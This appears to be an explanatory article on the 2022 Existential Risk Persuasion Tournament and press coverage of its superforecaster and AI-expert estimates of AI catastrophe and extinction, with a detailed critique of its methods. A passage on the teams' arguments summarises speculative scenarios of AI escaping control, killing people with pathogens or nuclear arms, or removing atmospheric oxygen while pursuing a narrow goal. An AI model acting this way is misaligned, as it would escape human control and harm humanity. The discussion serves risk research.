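# The Economist on superforecasters, AI experts and the odds of human extinction (2023)

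## What The Economist reported in July 2023

The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* (2023) describes a forecasting tournament in which AI specialists and people with a proven talent for prediction estimated how likely AI is to kill a large part of humanity, or nearly all of it, by 2100. The specialists gave much higher odds. The Economist published the article on 10 July 2023, the day the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which ran the tournament, released its 755-page report on the results.

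The article gave four figures:

| By 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median AI expert |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% (about 1 in 48) | 12% (about 1 in 8) |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% (about 1 in 260) | 3% (about 1 in 33) |

The percentages come second-hand from Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, a short notice on a digital-policy website that quotes the passage containing them. The article's framing, described later, comes from the same notice.

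### What the terms mean

A superforecaster is someone with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical and economic questions that are resolved within a year or two. The idea comes from the work of Philip Tetlock, a political psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania and a co-author of FRI's report. Tetlock and his colleagues Barbara Mellers and Don Moore created the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting contest sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence services. FRI drew its superforecasters from people who had earned the title in tournaments between 2011 and 2015, according to Dylan Matthews, who covered the results for the news site Vox (Matthews (2023), in *An unusual way to figure out if humanity is toast*).

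The AI experts in these figures are participants whom the organisers classed as specialists in AI. Matthews counts 32 of them, and about 30 answered the questions on AI risk, so the 12% and the 3% are medians of about 30 answers. The experts were not a random sample of their fields. According to Melton in *Phew! The Odds of Human Extinction by 2100 Do Not Exceed 6%!*, FRI recruited them by contacting organisations that work on existential risk (threats to the survival of humanity), including university departments, laboratories and companies, and by spreading the word on blogs and Twitter.

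The median is the middle answer, with half the group above it and half below, so one person who writes down 90% has little effect on it. But it doesn't show how much the answers varied, and on AI they varied widely. Matthews reports that among experts and superforecasters together, the most worried third had a median of 11% for human extinction, while the least worried third had a median of 0.115%.

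The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event in which more than 10% of humans die within five years. That is more than 800 million deaths in a population of about eight billion. Matthews compares this with the Second World War, which killed less than 4% of the world's population. Extinction meant a fall in the human population below 5,000, so an event could count as extinction even if a few thousand people survived.

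Any extinction would also count as a catastrophe, unless the decline were too slow to meet the five-year limit, so the lower figure in each column is part of the higher one. Dividing the lower figure by the higher shows roughly how likely each group thought an AI catastrophe was to end in extinction. The result is a quarter for the AI experts and a little under a fifth for the superforecasters. It is only approximate because the forecaster with the median answer on extinction need not be the one with the median answer on catastrophe. Still, it suggests that the two groups did not differ much on this question and disagreed mainly about whether a catastrophe would happen at all, which the experts rated nearly six times as likely as the superforecasters did.

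### Why the comparison was news

Tetlock's research makes it less obvious that people should side with specialists when outsiders disagree with them about their own subject. Matthews sums up the research as showing that most people forecast badly, but that the best forecasters can outperform even subject-matter experts "in some circumstances". The qualification matters here because the superforecasters had earned their reputation on short-run questions, and FRI's researchers call it an open question whether such accuracy carries over to long-run ones.

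The Economist had already published superforecasters' predictions for 2023 in *The World Ahead*, its annual issue on the coming year. Good Judgment's *Full Marks from The Economist* later reviewed the results. Eight of the nine questions had resolved, on matters such as China's growth, elections in Nigeria and Turkey and whether Vladimir Putin would stay in power. The ninth, on the war in Ukraine, was still open. Good Judgment is the commercial successor to Tetlock's project and sells forecasts, so it had an incentive to publicize good results. Even taken at face value, the full marks were for forecasts about a year ahead, while the end of the century was 77 years away.

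The timing also helped. On 30 May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and other public figures signed a one-sentence statement to call for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement did not include a probability of extinction. Six weeks later FRI published differing probabilities from two groups.

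### How the article framed the gap

Digital Watch described the superforecasters as more optimistic than the domain experts, both about AI and about catastrophe and extinction in general. Their 2.1% chance of losing at least 800 million people is low compared with the experts' 12%, but it still implies an expected loss of about 17 million lives, which few people would consider optimistic on its own.

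According to Digital Watch, the superforecasters accepted that AI could act as a "force multiplier" for other risks, but they were less sure about the dangers specific to AI. In the military sense, a force multiplier makes existing means more effective. Applied to AI, the term presumably means that the technology might, for instance, help someone design a pathogen or speed up a nuclear crisis, though a disease or a bomb would still do the killing. This differs from the scenario in which an AI system escapes human control and does the harm itself.

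The superforecasters also gave lower odds than the experts when all causes were counted together. The median superforecaster put the chance of a catastrophe of any kind by 2100 at 9%, while the median expert put it at 20%. For extinction from any cause, the figures were 1% and 6%. The experts here include specialists in nuclear war, biology and climate, so the comparison with the AI figures is not exact. Some of the gap on AI could arise because the superforecasters counted part of the same danger under other headings, such as pandemics or war, but that would not explain the large gap in the totals.

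The two groups also differed in how they expected society to respond to AI. A forecaster who expects governments and companies to react to early accidents by restricting the technology or switching systems off could give a much lower chance of disaster than one who expects a slow or divided response, even if both think a dangerous system is equally likely.

The last difference Digital Watch mentions concerns "the limits of human intelligence in dealing with risks". This seems to mean that the groups disagreed about how far people can rely on human ingenuity to cope with a new danger, a question that gets harder if the danger is more intelligent than the people trying to contain it.

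### Who passed it on, and what other outlets made of the gap

Two institutions with a stake in the subject publicised the article. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from AI, listed it in its newsroom without comment. The center had published the May statement asking the world to take extinction seriously, and an article that put the experts' chance of an AI catastrophe at about one in eight suited that message. The University of Pennsylvania's news service linked to the article because Tetlock is on the university's faculty. Its one-line description said Tetlock had co-published a working paper that "forecasted the probability of an Armageddon". That is slightly inaccurate, since the paper collected other people's forecasts and its most striking result was that they conflicted.

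The Economist also covered the subject in a podcast episode, *AI-pocalypse*, which spent roughly its first eleven minutes on it before turning to prison education and working men's clubs. The episode description leans towards warning. It describes the death of a tenth of the world as possible and the death of everyone as "not entirely impossible", and refers to "worrying predictions" from "two groups of experts". Calling both groups experts obscures the difference between them, because the superforecasters were generalists chosen for their forecasting record, not their knowledge of AI.

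Melton, the managing editor of the magazine Luckbox, took the opposite view in a piece published on a site for traders in the same month as the report. The title includes the word "Phew!", and the tone is one of relief. Melton acknowledges that the results could be reassuring or terrifying, depending on the reader's pessimism, and mentions the doctrine, attributed to the former US vice-president Dick Cheney, that a 1% chance of disaster should be treated as a certainty. But the piece concludes that the experts consider the worst outcome unlikely and the superforecasters consider it even less likely, so on this reading the gap between the two groups is more good news.

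Melton's breakdown by cause covers nuclear weapons but not AI. The median expert gave an 8% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100, twice the median superforecaster's 4%. For an AI catastrophe, the experts' figure was nearly six times the superforecasters'. On nuclear extinction, the experts' median was 0.55% and the superforecasters' 0.074%, a factor of about seven, close to the factor of eight for AI. So the superforecasters gave far lower odds of extinction than the specialists did for nuclear war as well as for AI, and nuclear war has been a danger for much longer. The experts gave higher odds for AI than for nuclear weapons, and the gap between the two groups on catastrophe was wider.

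Luckbox later covered the tournament again, this time focusing on AI and in a different tone. *Is AI Exciting New Tech or an Existential Threat?* describes the AI experts as "a little apprehensive" and the forecasters as much less so. It calls the chance of extinction slim, but it calls the experts' 12% estimate for catastrophe "frightening". Both Luckbox pieces draw on the same tournament, so the difference in tone comes from which results the writer picked.

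Matthews's article in Vox is the fullest of these accounts, and it combines alarm with doubt. It begins with alarm at both groups' estimates. Matthews calls the overall risks "astonishingly large" and points out that even the superforecasters' 1% for extinction from any cause makes the end of humanity more likely than an average American being audited on their taxes. If the lower estimate is already that high, the gap between the two offers little comfort. Matthews then asks whether anyone should believe the numbers and gives reasons for doubt, including the superforecasters' short-run record and the calm of the financial markets. The article ends by looking ahead to the tournament's questions about 2024 and 2030. Their results might show whose forecasts deserve more trust.

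Vox kept covering the story. In March 2024 it published *Why can’t anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024), about a follow-up study by FRI that examined the disagreement itself. In September 2025 it published *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025), whose headline continued "They were all wrong." By then, some of the short-run questions had known answers.

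The gap puzzled the researchers from the start, because the tournament had rewarded people for persuading one another. In the abstract of their report, *Forecasting existential risks*, Karger and colleagues (2023) ask why the experts' much higher estimates did so little to sway the superforecasters, and why the superforecasters' lower estimates did so little to sway the experts. The journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), reports that in four months of discussion neither side "materially moved the other's views".

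## How the tournament produced the figures

FRI collected the forecasts online between June and October 2022, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Ezra Karger, an economist and FRI's research director, explained the design in a podcast interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024) as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. About 500 people applied. According to a footnote in the report, quoted by a reader beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, two analysts independently judged from publications and work history who was an expert and in which field, and a third settled their disagreements after a group discussion. FRI wanted the number of experts in each field to match the number of questions about it, so it took more AI specialists than climate specialists. Applicants had to have at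 least three hours a week to spare, and the organisers offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy.

The tournament had 169 participants. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but the table in the same post shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions. The two totals are probably swapped, which would mean 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, about 30 of them AI specialists.

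Every participant had to answer the questions about extinction and catastrophe. Each also got a random selection from 45 shorter-term questions, on topics such as the cost of the largest AI training run. Karger says the team spent about six months on definitions, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered anything from public annoyance to the end of humanity. Participants received about three pages explaining what would count as an existential catastrophe caused by AI.

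### Four stages and three kinds of prize

Participants first forecast alone. FRI then put them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, with experts from all the fields mixed together, and asked them to revise their forecasts. In the third stage, it merged these into teams of both superforecasters and experts, who could debate each other. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants had to explain their forecasts in writing at every stage, and they wrote more than five million words. The last revisions came on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

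To reward persuasion, FRI gave cash prizes to the participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. For questions with an answer by 2024 or 2030, it also set money aside to reward accuracy once the answer was known. It measured accuracy with a proper scoring rule, under which people do best by reporting what they really believe.

Neither method helps with questions about 2100. Few people will work harder today for a small payment in 77 years, and nobody could be paid if humanity were extinct. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had noted in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on accuracy comes slowly and that good early indicators of the long run are hard to find. For the long-run questions, FRI therefore used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting other forecasters' answers.

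### Reciprocal scoring

Suppose five experts privately estimate the probability of some disaster by 2100 as 1%, 2%, 4%, 9% and 30%. Their median is 4%. Two superforecasters, Mara and Joel, have to predict that median without seeing the estimates. Mara predicts 5% and Joel predicts 12%, so their errors are one and eight percentage points. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a prize inversely proportional to the square of the error. The squares are 1 and 64, so Mara earns 64 times as much as Joel. FRI can pay them both as soon as the tournament closes.

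The idea is that forecasters who know the other side is careful can best predict its answer by doing the careful work themselves, so they should produce good forecasts of the disaster and not just good guesses about experts. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three forecasters who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win only if all three answers match. All three could win by answering zero. But if one of them always does the serious modelling, and the other two know it, they have to do it too.

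The example also assumes that everyone who makes the effort arrives at the same answer. This is doubtful for AI, since the two groups still gave very different answers after participants had spent months on the question. Predicting a careful person's forecast could therefore be quite different from predicting the truth.

There is also a formal version. A forecaster spends effort *e*, at a cost C(e), and gets a noisy clue about the true value θ. The clue has variance 1/e, so more effort makes it more precise. The forecaster then submits a forecast f to get the highest value of

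U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

where f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts, α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth, and π is the strength of the reward for being close to the others. The best f is a weighted average of two guesses, one about θ and one about f̄, with weights α and π. If everybody's clues are unbiased, both guesses come to the same number and the forecaster should simply report it. Raising π then buys more effort. If instead a group shares a bias and others can see it coming, a good prediction of that group will include the bias.

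Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten things such as Covid cases, the weather and oil prices for the end of the month. They promised one group prizes for forecasts close to the actual outcomes, promised a second group prizes for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters, and told a third that nobody would score them. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively. Reciprocal scoring therefore did about as well as rewarding accuracy, and both did better than no scoring. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, rewarding accuracy did slightly better than reciprocal scoring. This is decent evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try, but the forecasts were for less than four weeks ahead.

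The 2022 tournament used a slightly different form of the method. For each long-run question, participants gave their own probability, then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. FRI paid only for the two predictions. The published medians, including the 0.38% and the 3%, come from participants' own long-run forecasts, which Karger calls "unincentivised" in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris. Hadshar describes the long-run forecasts as incentivised, which is at best indirectly true, in that someone who researches AI risk to predict the experts may well improve their own forecast too.

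### The forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100

The Economist gave only the forecasts for 2100, but the tournament also asked about two earlier dates. The table shows the medians that Hadshar reports for 88 superforecasters and 29 or 30 AI experts, followed by the ratio and the difference between the two groups' medians.

| Caused by AI, by | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Extinction:** superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
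| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' | 200 | 37 | 7.9 |
| Difference in percentage points | 0.02 | 1.07 | 2.62 |
| **Catastrophe:** superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' | 35 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| Difference in percentage points | 0.34 | 4.27 | 9.87 |

(Hadshar's text puts the 2100 gaps at "around four times" for catastrophe and "around 10 times" for extinction. The post's own medians give 5.6 and 7.9.)

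From left to right, the ratios shrink and the differences in percentage points grow. The groups therefore disagree more about 2030 when measured by ratio, and more about 2100 when measured in percentage points. Karger argues that the right measure depends on what the forecast is for. If someone multiplies the probability of extinction by the damage to get an expected loss, the experts' expected loss for 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters'. If a government wants to keep the risk under a fixed limit, say 1%, the probability itself matters more. Both groups' forecasts are far below that limit for 2030, but only the experts' forecast exceeds it for 2100.

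I'd be careful with the 200 in any case.

The superforecasters' median for 2030 is one in a million, and people have little practice telling one in a million from one in 100,000. Raising the median to one in 100,000 would be a small change in absolute terms, but it would cut the ratio from 200 to 20.

The forecasts for earlier dates also show that the groups disagreed about timing. More than 90% of the superforecasters' extinction risk for the century falls after 2050, compared with a little over 60% of the experts'. The groups also differed on how often an AI catastrophe by 2050 would end in extinction. Dividing the median extinction forecast by the median catastrophe forecast gives 22% for the experts and 4% for the superforecasters. For 2100, the two groups look similar on this measure.

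The experts' median probability of extinction from all causes by 2100 was six times the superforecasters', and their median for catastrophe was a little over twice as high, so the groups were closer on these totals than on AI. (At one point in the interview Karger gives 6% and 1% as the AI extinction figures, but those are the totals for all causes.) The groups gave almost the same probability, about 0.004%, for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids. Karger takes this as a sign that the experts don't simply give higher numbers for everything. Forecasters can work out a rate for asteroid impacts from a long record, but they have no such record for AI.

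### What the teams argued

Each team wrote a summary of its members' arguments, and Hadshar condenses these further. Much of the debate was about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time to matter. Doubters said that making existing systems bigger might stop working and that a fundamental breakthrough was still needed. They also pointed to many failed predictions by AI enthusiasts. Others answered that recent systems had already done things most researchers would have thought very unlikely ten years earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that both groups had underestimated progress on several AI tests.

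The two groups disagreed much less about when advanced AI would arrive than about what would follow. According to Karger, the experts' forecast for an advanced AI system, which the question defined by a long list of capabilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. The experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

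The second big argument was about how AI could kill nearly everyone. One team of sceptics noted that two million people live in the Sahara and that perhaps ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes, so to get the population below 5,000, an AI would have to hunt down people who pose no threat to it. Another compared this to exterminating every raccoon. Sceptics added that people would fight back, with the armed forces of several nuclear powers. The worried side listed possible weapons, including engineered pathogens, nuclear arms and control of supply chains, and said that a machine able to improve itself might invent others. Some of their scenarios involved no hostility. An AI told to prevent corrosion might remove oxygen from the atmosphere. That would also kill people in the Sahara, so remoteness offers much less protection from an AI that ruins the environment than from one that hunts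 people. A catastrophe could also happen even if remote populations survived, because it requires the deaths of only a tenth of humanity.

Participants also disagreed about whether people would give AI that much power. Sceptics expected humans to stay in charge of anything dangerous, especially nuclear weapons, and governments to regulate once the danger became visible. Their opponents thought people would hand over important systems for efficiency, and armies would do so to make decisions faster. If AI improved suddenly, there might be no time to take control back. Karger considers regulation one of the main points on which the participants really differed. The disagreement is hard to settle by studying AI because it concerns how governments and companies behave.

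### If advanced AI arrives by 2070

A survey after the tournament allows a rough test of how much the first of these arguments matters. FRI asked participants for the chance of human extinction by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arisen by 2070, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The 78 superforecasters who replied gave a median of 1%, compared with their median of 0.225% for extinction by AI in the tournament. Among the roughly two dozen experts, the figure rose from 2% to 6%.

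When the forecasters assumed that AGI would arrive, the experts' figure fell from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times, but the gap between them grew from 1.8 to 5 percentage points. If doubts about AGI's arrival had been the main source of disagreement, this assumption should have brought the groups much closer together.

The comparison is flawed, though, because the questions differed. The tournament question was about extinction *caused by AI*, and a population below 5,000 counted as extinction. The survey question was about "human extinction" without further details, so a literal reader would have included every cause. And 1% and 6% are exactly the medians the two groups gave in the tournament for extinction from all causes. Some of the rise might therefore come from the wording rather than from AGI. With the deadline moved to 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%, a ratio of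 just over two, which again suggests that part of the dispute was about timing.

### The best predictors of other people

Hadshar also reports separate medians for the fifth of each group that did best at reciprocal scoring. For extinction caused by AI by 2100, the median was 0.088% among the 16 top superforecasters and 0.24% among the five top experts, the latter less than a tenth of the 3% for AI experts as a whole. For catastrophe, the medians were 1.82% and 3%. If people who are good at predicting others are also good at predicting the future, these results support the lower estimates.

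One good reason to hesitate is that there were only five experts. Another is that the superforecasters outscored them only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who belong to a small community and have spent years discussing forecasts with one another. Both groups predicted the experts about equally well. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, and Karger and colleagues found that those most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. Someone with a very high estimate could lose points for that mistake and still be right about AI.

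### Where they would put the money

Despite their different odds, the groups largely agreed on priorities. Before and after the tournament, FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, how they would assign 100 new researchers, and how they would spend $50 billion if nobody was yet spending anything. Both groups gave AI the largest share every time, except that in the later survey the superforecasters put nuclear war first for the $50 billion and AI second.

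The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI one, so it makes sense that they ranked nuclear war first when existing spending was left out of the question. The other two questions were about adding to what the world already spends, and Hadshar suggests that participants saw AI as underfunded by comparison. If so, they could think an AI catastrophe fairly unlikely and still believe that extra money would do the most good there.

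### How little anyone moved

At the start, the superforecasters' median private forecast of the chance of extinction by AI by 2100 was 0.5%, and the AI experts' was 6%. By the end, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. The gap had shrunk from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, and the ratio from 12 to about 8. The experts' median halved, which is more movement than the usual summary of the tournament implies. The superforecasters' median also fell, away from the experts', even though the experts had months to argue that the risk was high.

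Karger puts little weight on the experts' shift. It is statistically significant only if one treats the forecasts as independent, and people on the same teams had been reading each other's arguments. Many experts also dropped out, and news about AI safety during the tournament could have reassured some who stayed. Even among the most active participants, few changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

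## Explanations of the gap and criticism of the tournament

The gap between the groups was wider before they started debating. Poor debate might explain why they failed to agree later, but the original gap must have another cause, such as who took part or how FRI asked the question.

### Who took part

About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had been to an effective altruism meetup, according to a passage of the report quoted in a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity. If effective altruists worry more about AI than other specialists do, the experts' median is too high to represent AI specialists in general.

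A rough calculation shows how much too high the published median could be at most. The 42% covers experts from every field, but suppose it also holds for the 30 or so AI experts, which makes about 13 people, and that all 13 gave higher answers than the other 17. The median of the 30 would then fall between the 15th and 16th lowest answers, near the top of the 17. Without the 13, it would be the ninth lowest. In this extreme case, the published median would represent one of the more worried people outside the movement instead of a typical one. In practice the two groups' answers surely overlapped, so the bias would be smaller.

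The experts also didn't simply copy effective altruism's best-known estimates. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord, a founder of the movement, put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. The tournament's specialists gave 3% for extinction by AI, well below Ord's figure, and 0.55% for extinction by nuclear war, more than five times his. The higher nuclear figure is more surprising because Ord's category is broader than extinction. Worry about AI can also lead people to meetups, as when someone studies the subject, becomes alarmed and then looks for like-minded people.

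Karger is not very concerned about how the experts were selected, because their answers resemble those in earlier surveys of experts. But those surveys may also have selected for worried experts. A 2022 survey of AI researchers had a response rate of only 17%, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger also describes selection that would have the opposite effect. The most worried experts may have thought their time better spent reducing the risks than forecasting them for 50 hours. And three superforecasters turned FRI down because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, and preferred to do crosswords or read. If many people in each group reasoned like this, the experts' median is too low, the superforecasters' is too high, and the real gap is wider than the published one.

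In addition, 51% of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. *Deep Analysis*, a machine-written and unverified comparison of FRI's report with the later journal article, quotes the article as saying that 72 superforecasters and 39 experts completed all four stages. Those counts fit the dropout rates only if the tournament began with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, so Hadshar's totals were indeed swapped.

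The direction of the bias depends on who left. Suppose five experts start at 1%, 3%, 6%, 10% and 20%, and the two most worried leave. The median falls from 6% to 3%, as it did among the AI experts, though nobody has changed their forecast. If the two least worried leave instead, it rises to 10%. This bias arises only if the final median omits the people who left, and the journal article says it includes their forecasts "in relevant analyses". Karger thinks dropout was a big problem for measuring how much people changed their forecasts but not for the final medians, since those who stayed hardly changed theirs and those who left probably wouldn't have changed theirs much either.

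One reader thought the dropout rate hinted that the experts who agreed to take part may have been unusually open to unconventional ideas, including the idea that AI will kill everyone. Superforecasters routinely enter forecasting tournaments, but doing so is odd for a busy academic. The reader proposed testing this explanation with a personality questionnaire and a comparison group of academics from unrelated fields. This group would be a better control than an opinion poll, because its members would also have to give up a lot of time.

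### How the question was put

FRI also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whom it recruited online. Their median forecasts for 2100 were 2% for extinction by AI and 5% for extinction from any cause. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Karger's first reaction was that FRI had not needed to run a tournament.

FRI then asked the same people again, this time for odds in the form "1 in so many", and showed them eight to ten unlikely events with their true probabilities. The median for extinction by AI fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower than before. The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

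FRI changed both the format and the examples, so it is unclear which caused the difference. Some readers attributed it to the format, because people see percentages in election forecasts, where most numbers lie between 5 and 95, and odds in lotteries. Others thought the list of rare events mattered more. They suggested separating the two effects by showing some people rare events written as percentages and other people common events written as odds.

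In a partial test that Karger reports, FRI removed the least likely events from the list, and several people chose the lowest number that remained. They may have meant only that extinction by AI was as unlikely as anything on the page. If so, the estimate of 1 in 30 million was no more carefully considered than the estimate of 2%.

Examples can improve a forecast, though, sometimes by raising it. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed below one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez raised the guess to 1 in 70,000, closer to the answer Karger gave of about 1 in 50,000. But bee stings, unlike extinction by AI, have a known death rate.

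An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the format probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public. Most of the experts already had considered views, and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but FRI had not tested it on either group by September 2024, when Karger said it might.

The reader who had raised the problem replied that an effect "less" than the one on the public could still be large. If the new format lowered the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by a factor of 10,000, both far less than the effect on the public, the superforecasters' 0.38% would become about 1 in 263,000 and the experts' 3% about 1 in 333,000. The gap would disappear, and the superforecasters would be slightly more worried than the experts.

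There is some indirect evidence against an effect that large. The superforecasters' median forecast for extinction by AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, so they could evidently give very small percentages. The problem should also be less serious for the catastrophe forecasts, because people normally use percentages for numbers like 12%. The nearly sixfold gap on catastrophe is therefore somewhat safer to rely on than the eightfold gap on extinction.

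The list of earlier AI risk estimates that FRI showed participants may also have biased their forecasts. Four of the seven estimates were 5%, and the others were 10%, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. The experts' first median was 6%, which looks like anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, although the superforecasters had the same list and started at 0.5%. One participant, who gave extinction by AI a 22% chance, suspected that people treated 10% as the highest respectable answer and didn't dare exceed it, in which case the list would have lowered some forecasts.

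### What participants thought of the debate

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who expected more from AI than many of the others, thought the first round of persuasion was moderately productive. He found that further discussion achieved little after a couple of weeks, but the persuasion stages went on for nearly three months. The organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 of the 59 questions and to look at more if they could. McCluskey would rather have spent the time on a few of the most important points, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability.

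McCluskey wrote that many superforecasters suspected recent progress in AI was hype of the kind that had led to disappointment before. McCluskey's main success at persuasion was with someone who couldn't see how an AI could ever understand cause and effect, and who softened after reading Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for a mathematical theory of causation. McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact came from different views of how powerful it would become this century. Neither group seemed to know much that McCluskey didn't, and many of the changes of mind may have been "the blind leading the blind".

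Another participant made the opposite complaint, that most of the people worried about AI had only a surface knowledge of machine learning and had not dealt with the serious criticism of their position. Both complaints could be right. If so, the debate gave neither side much reason to change its view, and its failure is weak evidence about which side had the better case.

Some participants gave harsher accounts of the tournament. One, whom FRI had apparently counted as a superforecaster, denied being one and said that only about a third of the team joined the discussion. A member of that team held that humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world. Others recalled forecasts that gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. A few absurd answers hardly affect a median. Having many ordinary people among the superforecasters would matter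 more, but they would probably have raised the superforecasters' figure and made the gap look smaller, since the public's median for extinction by AI was 2%.

Participants who commented beneath FRI's announcement put much of the blame on the tournament's format. Teams debated in comment threads, where a reply could take more than a week. By then, one participant had forgotten the reasoning behind the original forecast. That participant had spent about 90 minutes on a single question about pandemics and never got to know a team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another kept wanting to set up calls. A biology expert found it hard to persuade superforecasters of the danger from engineered diseases, partly because the rules restricted the sharing of dangerous information. On AI, the same expert simply followed everyone else's predictions.

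Karger read many of the conversations as they happened and agrees that their quality varied. Some were excellent, and some were like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". In one typical exchange, an expert based a forecast on Ord's book, a superforecaster answered that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence, and the discussion went no further. Karger replies that critics can say of any study that people should have thought harder, and that no earlier study of these risks had got as much work out of experts and superforecasters. FRI still responded to the criticism by running a smaller, more closely guided debate in 2023. Its 22 participants also reached little agreement.

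### The explanation in the journal article

Karger and colleagues offer a psychological explanation in their 2025 article in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. They say the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants were Bayesian agents, who revise their probabilities exactly as far as the evidence warrants, but is less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when they run little risk of embarrassment from being proved wrong. People making forecasts for 2100 don't expect to have to explain them after that date.

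A Bayesian would consider the gap moderate. To go from 0.38% to 3%, a superforecaster would need evidence about eight times as likely if AI is going to cause extinction as if it isn't, which is about what a decent medical test provides. An expert would need equally strong evidence in the other direction to come down to 0.38%. During four months of argument, the two groups either didn't encounter evidence that strong or didn't recognise it.

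Karger and colleagues support their explanation with two findings about the strongest believers in AI risk. These participants made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, which fits the idea that people become less careful when nobody can check them. They also overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk would be, which suggests they thought their view was more widely shared than it was.

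The mechanism should apply to both groups, since the superforecasters were equally safe from correction. Their median moved slightly away from the experts' during the tournament. The mechanism may even count more against the superforecasters, because they earned their title on questions where they regularly found out when they were wrong, which they could not do with questions about 2100. However, the evidence mainly concerns the most worried participants, who are not the same group as the AI experts, since some of the experts thought the risk was low.

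The first finding has an innocent explanation, even for the most worried. Suppose one forecaster expects some measure of AI's power to grow by 20% a year and another expects 25%. After two years their forecasts are less than a tenth apart, but after 78 years, the time from the tournament to 2100, the second forecast is 24 times the first. Two sincere and careful forecasters can therefore nearly agree about the short run and differ widely about the long run. Karger makes a similar point in the interview when he says that it is very hard to tell, near the start of a curve, whether it will stay flat or shoot up. The second finding is harder to explain away, though it concerns other people's opinions and not AI itself.

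The journal article also criticizes the tournament's design. In the Delphi method, an older way of collecting expert judgments, participants usually stay anonymous and see each other's views only in a controlled form. FRI let participants see one another's forecasts and reasons early, and participants were not necessarily anonymous after the first stage. According to passages quoted in *Deep Analysis*, Karger and colleagues now think this "may have been a mistake", because people change their minds more easily when they have not committed themselves in public. One participant wondered whether strong team identities had made both groups stubborn.

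Participants who gave high odds for AI also tended to give high odds for engineered diseases and nuclear war, which the explanations above don't easily account for. Their answers may have reflected how pessimistic or optimistic they were in general. But Karger points out that the risks may be connected, since better AI could make it easier to build a biological weapon, and that the tournament's results aren't enough to distinguish between these possibilities.

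### Whom to believe

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, responded to the results on 20 July 2023 in "The Extinction Tournament". *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a page in an archive of the blog, reproduces a passage in which he describes the project as an attempt to reach "consensus estimates" with the best available techniques. Alexander thought AI more dangerous than the tournament's medians implied, so he asks in the post whether anyone may look at such estimates and still disagree.

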